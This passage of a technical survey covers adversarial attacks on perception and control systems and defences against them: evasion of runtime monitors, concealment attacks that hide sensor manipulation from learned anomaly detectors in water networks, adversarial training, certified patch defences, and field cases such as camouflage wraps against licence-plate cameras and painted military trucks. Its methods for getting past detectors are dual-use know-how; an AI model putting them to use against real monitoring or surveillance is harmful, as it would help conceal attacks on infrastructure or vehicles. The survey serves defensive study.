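PercepGuard's results vary widely, even for the errors it was designed to find. Its developers reported that it caught 99% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of normal sequences. If attacks and normal sequences were equally common, this would give an F1 score of about 0.97 (a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct). *Fight Fire with Fire* measured an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which an attack made a detector mistake cars for pedestrians. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via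 LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024), PercepGuard flagged only 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That attack left the labels correct but shifted the boxes slightly to mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go.

The strictest tests come from *FlyTrap* (2025), which describes the umbrella that draws camera drones towards it. The researchers also designed the attack to keep the tracker's box in the proportions of a standing person and shrink it gradually, as if the person were walking away. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with that of a separate detector and checks the person's posture over time, so for this defence the pattern also had to fool the detector and imitate a natural pose. The table gives alarm rates on recorded video, averaged over four trackers.

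| Monitor | No umbrella | Harmless umbrella | Original attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not tested | 60.7% | 2.8% |
| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

The adaptive attack evaded PercepGuard almost completely and shrank the box about as effectively as before. VOGUES still raised an alarm about half the time, but an ordinary umbrella triggered it even more often. An operator who adjusted it to ignore ordinary umbrellas would probably miss most of the attacks too. The researchers had to rebuild part of VOGUES because its developers had not released that part, so the original might do somewhat better.

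In a simulator test with a single attacked flight, the attack also evaded VisionGuard, which predicts the drone's own speed and looks for abrupt changes. At some settings, VisionGuard raised an alarm during normal tracking but not during the attack, which pulled the drone in smoothly.

PhySense compares more properties, including an object's three-dimensional shape, its texture and how it interacts with other objects. An attacker has to pass all these checks with the same printed pattern, which should get harder as checks are added. *FlyTrap* argues that an attacker could get past PhySense by imitating human behaviour, but does not test this.

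### Agreement between frames, sensors and vehicles

False lidar points are easier to detect when they appear only briefly. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes a check that compares successive scans, and reports that it detected over 98% of false vehicles inserted into single frames. Two earlier checks, CARLO and Shadow-Catcher, reached 94.5% and 94%. Detection was poor for false pedestrians and cyclists, which consist of fewer points. An attacker who could keep a false vehicle moving plausibly from scan to scan would also leave much less inconsistency for this check to detect.

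*AD$^2$* (2026) applies the idea to driving systems that map images directly to steering, with no list of objects to check. It trains a classifier to recognise whether cameras with overlapping views agree and whether successive images are consistent. This suits attacks that alter one camera's image data. A patch on a real billboard appears consistently in every camera that has it in view, so the classifier may have no inconsistency to detect. Agreement between different kinds of sensor is stronger evidence, though an attack can be designed to keep camera and lidar consistent.

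Cars that share sensor data have a similar problem, because an attacker can send data that are correct wherever the receiving car can check them with its own sensors, and false elsewhere. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* (2026) shows how this undermines checks on single frames. The defence it proposes also tests whether each car's reports change as the scene does, and keeps a trust record for each sender.

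### Monitors that learn how a plant normally behaves

A water network may have dozens of sensors and no complete set of equations. Its operators can instead train a neural network on data from normal operation. A common choice is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its own input. With n sensors, the monitor computes the average squared difference between each reading xᵢ and its reproduction x̂ᵢ:

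ε = (1/n) · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

The monitor raises an alarm when the autoencoder's reconstruction error ε, averaged over a short period, exceeds a threshold. The autoencoder was trained only on normal data, so it should reproduce abnormal readings badly. But the monitor is also a trained model, so an attacker can try to evade it.

The attacker's limits differ from those in image attacks. Pumping stations and reservoirs can be kilometres apart, each with its own controller, so an intruder may reach only a few sensors. The false readings also have to fit the true ones. If the attacker reports a falling tank level while an untouched flow meter shows water pouring in, the combination is impossible even though each reading is normal by itself.

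Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested attackers under these limits. They used data from a simulated water distribution network with 43 sensors and a real test network with 82. In each case somebody was already manipulating the plant, and the false readings served to conceal it. They compared three methods:

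- A replay attack repeats readings recorded on an earlier, normal day.
- A white-box attack knows the monitor and adjusts the readings that contribute most to ε, keeping each within its normal range.
- A black-box attack trains its own autoencoder on intercepted normal data, then uses it to turn abnormal readings into normal-looking ones.

The table gives the share of manipulated time steps that the monitor caught.

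| Concealment | Simulated network | Test network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| All sensors, replay | 0% | 7% |
| All sensors, white-box | 14% | 7% |
| All sensors, black-box | 14% | 31% |
| Sensors of one controller, replay | 36% | 64% |
| Sensors of one controller, white-box | 34% | 12% |
| Sensors of one controller, black-box | 34% | 36% |

Replay works best for an attacker who controls every sensor, and it requires no computation. If the attacker controls only some of them, the old readings do not match the true readings from the rest. Erba and colleagues conclude that replay causes more alarms than no concealment when the attacker controls less than 95% of the sensors. In their own results, however, the effect depends on which sensors the attacker controls, since replaying the readings from one controller's sensors in the simulated network reduced detection from 60% to 36%.

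On the test network, the white-box attack reduced detection from 68% to 12% by changing the readings of 4 of 82 sensors. A black-box attack, made without knowledge of the monitor, was less effective but still halved the detection rate. Only 16 hours of normal readings were enough to train a successful black-box attack on all sensors.

Erba and colleagues then ran the monitor live on the test network. It detected four of five manipulations when the attacker did not conceal them, but none when the attacker concealed them and could change every reading. Computing a black-box set of false readings took about 5 milliseconds, well within the 10 seconds between the monitor's samples. In seven hours without an attack, the monitor raised two false alarms that lasted ten minutes each.

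In the later paper *White-box Concealment Attacks Against Anomaly Detectors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Erba and Tippenhauer completely evaded a wide range of monitors, including some that do not use neural networks, and had to change fewer samples than earlier black-box attacks did. One cause, according to *Assessing Model-free Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems Against Generic Concealment Attacks* (2022), is that developers validate these monitors on public data that contain few attacks, so good results are weak evidence that a monitor can detect concealed ones.

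Attackers have since begun to account for the physics. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) describes an attack that restricts projected gradient descent (PGD) to changes that respect the relations between sensors, because monitors reject changes that break them. The power-grid attacks in *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) hold CUSUM or z exactly at the threshold but ignore the equations that link the grid's voltages and flows, so a monitor that tests those equations might detect them. According to the 2026 paper, no one has yet measured how much a strict physical law reduces the attacker's options.

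### Why deployment makes detection harder

An operator who has seen no alarms cannot tell whether there were no attacks or the monitor missed them, because nobody labels the altered readings as researchers can in an experiment. Urbina and colleagues explain that no single kind of test solves this problem. Researchers can measure how often false alarms occur using data from a working plant, but they may not attack the plant to measure the damage. They can run any attack in a simulator, but its false-alarm rate is unrealistic. A test plant falls between the two, though some attacks would break its pumps.

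In the water networks, 0.5% of the learned monitor's errors on normal training data exceeded its alarm threshold. Before any averaging, that rate produces one false alarm every 50 hours with a sample every 15 minutes, as in the simulated network, but one every ten seconds at a car's frame rate.

Detection gets harder as the physical system changes. Pumps wear, engineers rearrange pipes, and drones carry new loads, so the residuals grow even without an attack. Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* that an attacker can hide in the growing difference between a plant and its model. Operators can retrain the model on recent data, but if a slow attack is already under way, the new model will learn to treat the false readings as normal.

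A monitor that checks a robot's motion can miss an attack on a learned controller. The monitor can use the laws of motion to predict where the robot's gripper will be a tenth of a second after a given command, and so compute a residual for its position. But those laws don't determine which command the controller should give, and no formula lists the many good ways to reach for a bowl. If a patch makes the arm move smoothly to the wrong object, the motors carry out the commands, the measured position matches the prediction and the residual stays near zero. A monitor could still enforce simple rules, such as a speed limit near people, but these rules don't show whether the robot is doing the right task.

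Defenders also have little time to react. The operators of the water-treatment plant had three to five minutes before a hidden attack made the water dangerously acidic. The road patch of Sato and colleagues moved a car out of its lane in 0.9 seconds on average. A monitor that needs ten frames at 20 frames a second takes 0.5 seconds, more than half of that time, before the driver or the car can react.

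### A fallback that the attacker can trigger

An alarm is useful only if the machine can do something safer than carrying on. Urbina and colleagues call the response to alarms one of the biggest open problems, and suggest measuring the harm done by a false response just as one measures false alarms. For a car that can stop or continue, stopping is the better choice if

p · C_miss > (1 − p) · C_stop

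where p is the probability that the alarm is real, C_miss is the harm from ignoring a real attack and C_stop is the harm from stopping for nothing. If only one alarm in 1,800 is real, as in the earlier example of a car's input detector, ignoring an attack would have to be about 1,800 times as harmful as a needless stop.

An attacker can also choose where the needless stop happens. Hard braking may do little harm on an empty street, but on a motorway it can cause a collision with the car behind. The attacker then has no reason to hide from the monitor, because the aim is to trigger it. A more sensitive monitor makes this easier, just as the cautious car that Choi and colleagues describe is easier to stop with a false obstacle. They leave open how designers might rearrange the car's states and transitions to make it less vulnerable.

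Dash and colleagues found the same problem with their drones. When large false readings pushed a drone too far off course, its fail-safe mode made it abandon the mission and land. This stopped the original attack, but they note that an attacker could trigger the fail-safe to make a drone land where the attacker wants.

A machine under attack can sometimes continue safely instead of stopping. *PID-Piper*, by Dash, Li and colleagues, describes a second controller that takes over when a robotic vehicle is attacked. With this controller, vehicles completed 83% of their missions and never crashed. With an earlier recovery method, they completed 13% and crashed or stalled in 37%. The extra controller increased the processor's load by about 7%.

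A flight controller can also be designed to tolerate false readings without waiting for an alarm. *ARMOR* (2025) reports that its learned controller completed 87% of simulated or real missions under attacks on satellite positioning, with no crashes, while one of the two comparison controllers crashed in half of them.

Both approaches work only if the vehicle still has some correct measurements. A drone that receives false satellite positions can fly for a while using its gyroscope and accelerometer, but a car whose only camera has missed a stop sign has no other measurement of the sign.

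## Training and designing models to resist manipulated inputs

Developers can try to build a model that gives the right output even when its input has been manipulated, instead of trying to detect the manipulation. The system then needs no alarm, and no fallback that an attacker could trigger. Most of this work uses adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images. Certified defences come with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the output on a given input.

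### Adversarial training

An attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most. In adversarial training, the developer looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after that change:

min over θ: E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here f_θ is the network and E is the average over the training images. Developers approximate the inner maximum with projected gradient descent (PGD). A common recipe for the small photographs of CIFAR-10 is:

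1. Take a batch of training images and add a small random change to each.
2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the current network, keeping the total change within 8/255.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed images.
4. Repeat with the next batch, computing new attacks against the adjusted network.

Many developers use a loss called TRADES, which adds the error on the unaltered image to β times the difference between the outputs for the unaltered and attacked images. Raising β usually makes the network more robust but less accurate on unaltered images, partly because it can no longer use the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described.

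Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that the ten attack steps make each training step take about nine times as much computation. For training as a whole, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) cite an increase of 3 to 30 times in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an undefended one of the same design.

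### How robust the best models are

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. Its maintainers test each network with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and lower the score if someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026 a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranked first on CIFAR-10, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The ranking omits a slightly better result from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues (2025).

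| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under changes up to 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Much of the progress came from training on more images, most of them made by image generators. In one comparison by Wu, Song and colleagues, a transformer trained only on real photographs correctly classified 56.9% of images under a PGD attack. The same design correctly classified 73.8% when nine tenths of its training images were synthetic. This fits the theory that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

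However, the scores may overstate how well these networks handle new images. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RobustBench*, found that large synthetic collections contain images very similar to those in the test set. Training on the 1% of synthetic images closest to the test set could make a network about as robust as training on all of them.

On ImageNet, whose images are larger and fall into 1,000 classes, researchers usually test perturbations half as large, up to 4/255. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% accuracy under attack and 83.9% on unaltered images. The earlier best under attack was 59.6%. They trained a network with a billion parameters on images shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, using weak two-step attacks, then finished with a short period of larger images and three-step attacks. This took about 12 times as much computation as the earlier best model, while full-size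 images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 250 times as much. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports a further small gain, to 71.54% under attack.

### The loss of ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary model of exactly the same design was known, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The newest robust models lose less accuracy, but they are still well behind the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10. The top-ranked robust network makes more than 12 times as many errors on unaltered images as those classifiers.

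If the best ordinary classifier fails on every attacked image, as the ordinary network in the table does, the robust network makes fewer errors overall only when attackers manipulate more than about 7% of inputs. A mail filter may face such a rate, but a car almost certainly does not. Adversarial training is therefore worthwhile for the car only if an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

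### Whether larger networks would solve the problem

Bartoldson and colleagues reached first place by studying how robustness grows with scale. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but E does not. In the full version, B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

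The fit showed that earlier developers had trained overly large networks on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters scored 71.59%, beating the previous record holder, which had 267 million and used the same amount of computation. The network that scored 73.71% took more than 10²¹ operations to train.

The formula also predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. With current methods, even reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

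To find out why there might be such a limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 test images that the best network had misclassified under attack. The people labelled about 64% of them correctly. The team classed 727 images as invalid, meaning that fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and no person gave it with high confidence. On 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. For example, the attack had made a horse look like another animal.

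Assuming people would have recognised every image the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test would be 90.5%, close to the predicted limit. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the only human raters were three members of the team and the prediction extrapolates far beyond any network they trained. But the study shows that a perfect score on this test is the wrong goal. Most of the network's failures were still on valid images. Without the invalid ones, its accuracy rises only to 79.5%, compared with an estimated 96.5% for people.

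*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) argues, based on tests of robust ImageNet classifiers, that robustness doesn't necessarily make a network categorize images as people do.

### Why this does not protect against patches

A budget of 4/255 lets an attacker change every number in an image by up to four brightness levels. A patch covering 2% of a 224 by 224 pixel image is a 32 by 32 square, and the attacker can set each of its 3,072 numbers to anything from 0 to 255. A network may learn to ignore faint patterns across the whole image and still rely heavily on bold local ones, such as a letter or an outline, which a patch can easily contain.

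Wang, Li and colleagues measured part of this effect using the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. They tested their network against faint changes of up to 4/255 per number, which give an L1 distance of more than 2,300 if every number moves by the full amount. They also tested concentrated changes with an L1 budget of 75, enough to move 75 numbers from one end of the scale to the other. Accuracy was 71.0% under the faint changes and 46.7% under the concentrated ones, although the concentrated changes were less than a thirtieth as large in total. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can reach an L1 distance of 3,072.

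Developers can train on patches instead, but the network may then fail on patches of a different size or design. A certified defence avoids this problem because its proof covers every pattern within the limits it assumes.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for small changes spread across the picture. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, and outputs the label that the network gives most often. If a noisy copy gets this label with probability p, and p is above one half, no change with an L2 distance smaller than

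R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R is the certified radius. A small change to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, but the shifted cloud largely overlaps the old one, so the most common label cannot lose its majority. The maintainers of RobustBench cite the 2019 work of Cohen and colleagues on this method as an example of a provable guarantee.

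With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each colour value by less than half a brightness level. R is therefore far too small to cover the change a sticker makes.

The defender must also estimate p by running the network. If 100 copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident of a radius of 0.75, and 1,000 copies raise this to 1.23. For a camera that records 20 frames a second, 1,000 copies per frame would require 20,000 network runs a second.

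### PatchCleanser's two rounds of masking

*PatchCleanser* (2021) describes a certified defence against patches that works with any image classifier. The defence covers parts of the image with blank masks and compares the resulting labels. The defender needs to know the patch's maximum size, but not its location or appearance.

The masks must be large enough, and close enough together, that at least one of them covers the whole patch wherever it is. If the patch is at most p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide (*PatchCURE*, 2023). For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel picture, six positions in each direction, spaced 33 pixels apart, are enough. This gives 36 masks, each 64 pixels wide.

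1. Cover the picture with each mask in turn and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. If they disagree, take each mask whose label differs from the most common one. Keep it in place, add each of the 36 masks as a second one, and classify again.
3. If every one of these two-mask pictures gets the same label as the first mask alone did, output that label.
4. If no mask passes this test, output the most common label from the first round.

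Suppose a patch on a stop sign makes the classifier output "speed limit" under 35 of the 36 masks. The remaining mask covers the patch, so the classifier outputs "stop sign". The patch stays covered when a second mask is added, so the label stays "stop sign" and the defence outputs it.

The defender can certify an unaltered picture if the classifier labels it correctly under every possible pair of masks, including the same mask used twice. The proof starts from the fact that some mask covers the patch and gives the correct label, so the first-round masks cannot all agree on a wrong one. A wrong minority label cannot pass the second round, because one of the added masks covers the patch and restores the correct label. If the correct label is in the minority, the mask that covers the patch passes the second round.

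*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser, tested on ImageNet with a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, had an accuracy of 83.9% on unaltered images and a certified accuracy of 62.1%. This means that for 62.1% of the test images, no patch of that size can cause an error, whatever its content or position, even if the attacker knows the whole defence. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, since the defence may also resist attacks on images it cannot certify. The defender can check the guarantee only on unaltered test images with known labels, so there would be no way to tell whether it covers an image from a car's camera on the road.

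The defence is slow because even an unaltered picture takes 36 runs of the classifier. Done one after another at 5 milliseconds each, these take 0.18 seconds, in which our car travels 2.4 metres. A patch that makes ten masks disagree can force up to 360 more runs, so an attacker could slow the defence down without fooling it. PatchCURE reduces the work by applying the masks to features inside the network, so the early layers need to run only once.

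### Guaranteed warnings and object detectors

One round of masks is enough if the defender only needs a warning. The system warns if any masked picture gets a different label from the unmasked one. If a patch causes an error, the mask that covers the patch should restore the correct label and trigger the warning. This works only if the classifier labels the patch-free picture correctly under every mask. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best earlier methods failed to certify one in four ImageNet images.

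HiCert also warns if the classifier has low confidence under any mask. It can therefore certify a picture that gets a wrong label under some masks, provided the classifier's confidence is low each time. With a 2% patch, this cut the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy from 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms. As Zhou, Wei and colleagues acknowledge, a system that warned about every picture would certify every picture. HiCert's extra check can only add to the warnings given by the simple one-round rule, and extra warnings are a serious drawback for a camera that records 20 frames a second.

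*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give a picture several labels, such as "car" and "pedestrian". Object detectors are harder to protect because they also have to locate each object, and a mask can cover a small object completely. A defender could run the detector on many masked copies of the picture and keep every box found in any of them. It would then be hard for a patch to hide a person if one of the masks covered the patch but left the person visible. However, an appearing attack would become easier, because it would only need to produce a false box in one copy. Certified defences for detectors exist, but the two that Zheng and colleagues tested did worse than the best patch finders.

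### Robot policies and small computers

Xu and colleagues applied adversarial training to OpenVLA. They retrained only its visual encoder E, using the original encoder E₀ as a reference for each camera image v:

minimise ½ ‖E(v) − E₀(v)‖² + ½ ‖E(v with patch) − E₀(v)‖²

The first term preserves the encoder's behaviour on ordinary images. The second makes it treat a patched image as if the patch were not there. To give the encoder varied examples, the researchers trained it on every intermediate version of each patch as they computed it, and started a new patch from random colours every 1,000 steps. The rest of the model stayed the same.

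The table shows how often the robot failed its task in simulation, averaged over LIBERO's four task groups. UADA and UPA are older attacks whose patches were not used in training.

| Patch | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random noise | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| Xu and colleagues | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining almost eliminated the harm from random noise and raised the failure rate by only 1.5 percentage points when no patch was present. It also helped against both older attacks, so the encoder learned more than how to ignore one patch design. But the robot still failed most of its tasks, including at least 87% of the long ones, when any of the computed patches was in view. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they computed new patches against the retrained encoder, as an adaptive attacker would, so failure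 rates under such an attack may be higher.

The choice of cameras may also affect how well a model resists patches. Xu and colleagues' patches raised the failure rate by 75 percentage points on OpenVLA, which uses one camera, but by 62 on OpenVLA-OFT and 31 on π0, which both also use a wrist camera. The researchers suggest that π0 was the most resistant because its developers included wrist images from the start of training, though the models differ in other ways too.

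For robots and cars with small computers, the main drawback of adversarial training is that it needs large networks. Wu, Song and colleagues report that one of the leading CIFAR-10 designs needs 38.8 billion operations for a single picture of 32 by 32 pixels, and that their smaller transformer scored slightly higher with 21.9 billion. On RobustBench, the best ResNet-18, a much smaller type of network, keeps 58.5% accuracy under attack, 15 points less than the leader. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a developer can halve the size of a network without losing robustness by using about 10% more computation in training, which would move some of the computation from the robot to the data centre.

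### What a guarantee is worth

A guarantee of robustness within a perturbation budget, such as 8/255, is useful because every other claim of robustness lasts only until someone finds a better attack. RobustBench has many examples. One 2020 defence scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% under a later attack, and another defence, based on a 2021 design, fell from 71.3% to 64.2%. The guarantee may still seem irrelevant to a car, since an attacker with a sticker or a laser has no reason to keep to the budget.

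The ranking also includes a network with a proven accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255, which no future attack can push it below. AutoAttack brought it down to 32.64%, almost exactly that limit. But the network is right on only 44.73% of unaltered pictures, too few for driving a car. Adversarial training without a proof gives far better results at the same budget, and the leading scores have so far survived several years of attempts to lower them.

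Guarantees against patches are more useful because their size limit corresponds to something an attacker physically has to do. If a traffic sign 75 centimetres wide fills the image, a patch covering 2% of the image is a sticker about 11 centimetres square. The guarantee covers any pattern on a sticker of that size. It does not cover a larger sticker or, in the single-patch version described here, several stickers like those Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign in 2017.

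When the camera records the whole road, the physical size of patch that a defence covers also depends on distance. If a 30-centimetre pattern appears 30 pixels wide at 10 metres, a defence against patches up to 32 pixels wide covers it until the car is about 9 metres away. Our car has to start braking at 15 metres, so the guarantee would last long enough. A poster one metre wide would exceed the 32-pixel limit at 31 metres, before the car had to brake.

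## Evasion outside the laboratory and what standards and laws require

Researchers who study evasion attacks choose the conditions, count the attempts and publish the results. Outside the laboratory, most of what outsiders know about how people try to keep a car out of a police database, or hide a military truck from a drone, comes from news reports and photographs, because the people doing it rarely publish anything.

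### A patterned car and a licence-plate camera

Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, makes roadside cameras that photograph passing vehicles and read their licence plates. More than 5,000 law enforcement agencies use them, according to company figures in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026). The cameras also record a vehicle's make, colour and body type, so a driver who hides only the plate can still be tracked, as Motor1's *Woman Notices Flock Cameras. Then She Does Something Drastic* notes.

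In August 2026, at the hacker conference Def Con in Las Vegas, the security researcher Bill Swearingen presented a pattern meant to hide a whole car from this software. He and the YouTube channel Donut Media had wrapped a 2009 Toyota Yaris in it and driven it past a working Flock camera. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera filmed the car but its detection software logged nothing. The pattern left the plate uncovered, because obscuring a plate is illegal. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if its software is at least 75% confident that it sees a car, so a pattern that lowers the confidence below that level also keeps the plate out of the records.

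Swearingen's noRecognition project uses a model that generates a pattern, checks whether a detector still recognises the object underneath, and adjusts the pattern if it does. He says he has run about 31 million of these tests and beaten all 11 open-source detectors he tried. TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026) describes some of these detectors as software used in systems associated with Flock, Axon body cameras and the face-recognition company Clearview AI. Tests against open-source software on a computer are weaker evidence than tests against the finished products, which may use retrained models and additional sensors.

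In Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026), Swearingen says that a pattern that works against one model often fails against several others, and that he is still searching for one that works against many. Beating 11 detectors therefore does not mean that one pattern beats them all. Attackers who compute patches on surrogate models have the same difficulty.

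Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026) called the Def Con demonstration encouraging but only a single test. A later Donut Media video made the result look less impressive. As Carscoops (2026) describes it, the camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view. It is unclear whether the windows of the car at Def Con were also covered.

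The tests included too few passes to establish much about the success rate or the effect of distance, speed or darkness. It is also unclear how much the computed pattern contributes. Covering the windows removes one of a car's most recognisable features, so any busy wrap might have lowered the camera's confidence. A fair test would compare the pattern with an ordinary wrap over the same surfaces. Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison in their robot tests, using random squares.

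Independent testers would have trouble filling these gaps. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot train on them, and Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* (2026) notes that he has published little technical detail. IPVM, which tests surveillance equipment, says it repeatedly offered to pay full price for Flock's products and that Flock blocked the purchases.

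The lack of measurements matters to people who buy the patterns. A crowdfunding campaign for noRecognition clothing had raised more than $40,000 when Fast Company reported on it. Each garment has a pattern generated for one person, so a successful test of one shirt would not show that another works. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) criticises researchers for making broad claims about patches after limited physical tests, and warns that people who rely on such tools to avoid detection may be in great danger if the tools fail.

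### A measured test on an open plate reader

*Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) gives the kind of figures that the Def Con demonstration lacks, but for a free program called fast-alpr rather than a commercial camera. Kalidasu and Ganapathy used the program's parameters and 240 photographs of one car to compute a pattern for a printed border around the plate. They designed the border to disturb both the network that finds the plate and the network that reads it.

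They then photographed the car from different distances and angles, in four kinds of light. The border reduced the number of correct readings by 49.2% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. A second border was designed to make the program output a particular false number, which differed from the real one by only two characters. It succeeded in 13.8% of photographs.

At night with a camera flash, the first border increased the program's correct readings by 35%. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the border made the plate easier to find, while the plate's reflective surface kept the characters legible. They did not test infrared cameras, so it is unclear how the border would perform against plate readers that use an infrared flash.

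The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing. AI assistants wrote all the code and suggested the two main techniques, which allow for changes in perspective and keep the pattern smooth. An attacker therefore now needs less expertise, but still needs the target's parameters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy do not claim that their border would work on another plate, vehicle or reader. They chose not to test it on commercial systems, to avoid helping real attackers.

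They also argue that the border is legal in Texas because it stays outside the plate and hides none of the text. They base this on state law and on court decisions about ordinary plate frames, so a court could decide differently about a border meant to defeat a camera. Cluley considers it unclear whether driving a car with an adversarial wrap might become an offence.

### Tyres on aircraft and stripes on trucks

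In 2023 Russian forces began laying tyres on the wings and bodies of bombers at Engels air base, which Ukrainian drones had repeatedly attacked. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles that compare camera images with stored pictures of targets, though some observers thought they were there to absorb damage.

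The main support for this view comes from Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, who said in September 2024 that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft from above with tyres on its wings. The War Zone took this as confirmation of Russia's purpose. But Moore gave no figures and, as Business Insider notes, did not specifically mention the Russian aircraft. The remark is good evidence that the US military thinks the trick works against some models, but weaker evidence about why Russia used it or whether it ever saved an aircraft.

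Russian forces also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, probably to draw missiles away from the real ones. In the terminology of attacks on object detectors, the tyres would be a hiding attack and the painted bombers an appearing attack.

A similar method spread to trucks in 2026. According to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage*, pro-Russian bloggers began reporting it in late May and said it was meant to deceive drones that use AI to follow targets. Ukraine was then using drones such as the US-made Hornet to attack supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes two designs, one of straight zebra-like stripes and one of swirling leaf shapes. Both cover most of the truck, including the wheels, which Swearingen found hard to hide on the Yaris.

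Nothing suggests that anyone computed these designs. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the paint makes a truck look unlike the pictures in the model's training data. The painted trucks still count as adversarial examples, but they exploit gaps in the training data rather than a weakness found by computation.

The paint also has drawbacks. It makes a truck easier for people to notice, which matters because a human authorises every strike, a spokesman for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL. Newdick adds that infrared sensors may not be affected, and that developers could train drones to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Ukraine's defence ministry says that its system uses shape, surface texture and heat to tell real equipment from decoys, according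 to Euromaidan Press (2026). Heat would be the most useful of these against paint.

How well the paint works is unknown. Brave1's spokesman said both sides keep adapting but declined to give specifics. To measure this, researchers would need to know how often drones missed striped and plain trucks under similar conditions, and both armies have reasons to keep those figures secret.

Much may depend on how fast each side can adapt. Humphreys expects that developers would need thousands of pictures of painted trucks to retrain a model, and the other side could then change the paint. Moore made the same point about aircraft, saying that if retraining takes six months, an enemy can replace the tyres with something else the next day. Moore therefore wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures and retrain models themselves.

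### Whether real attackers compute gradients

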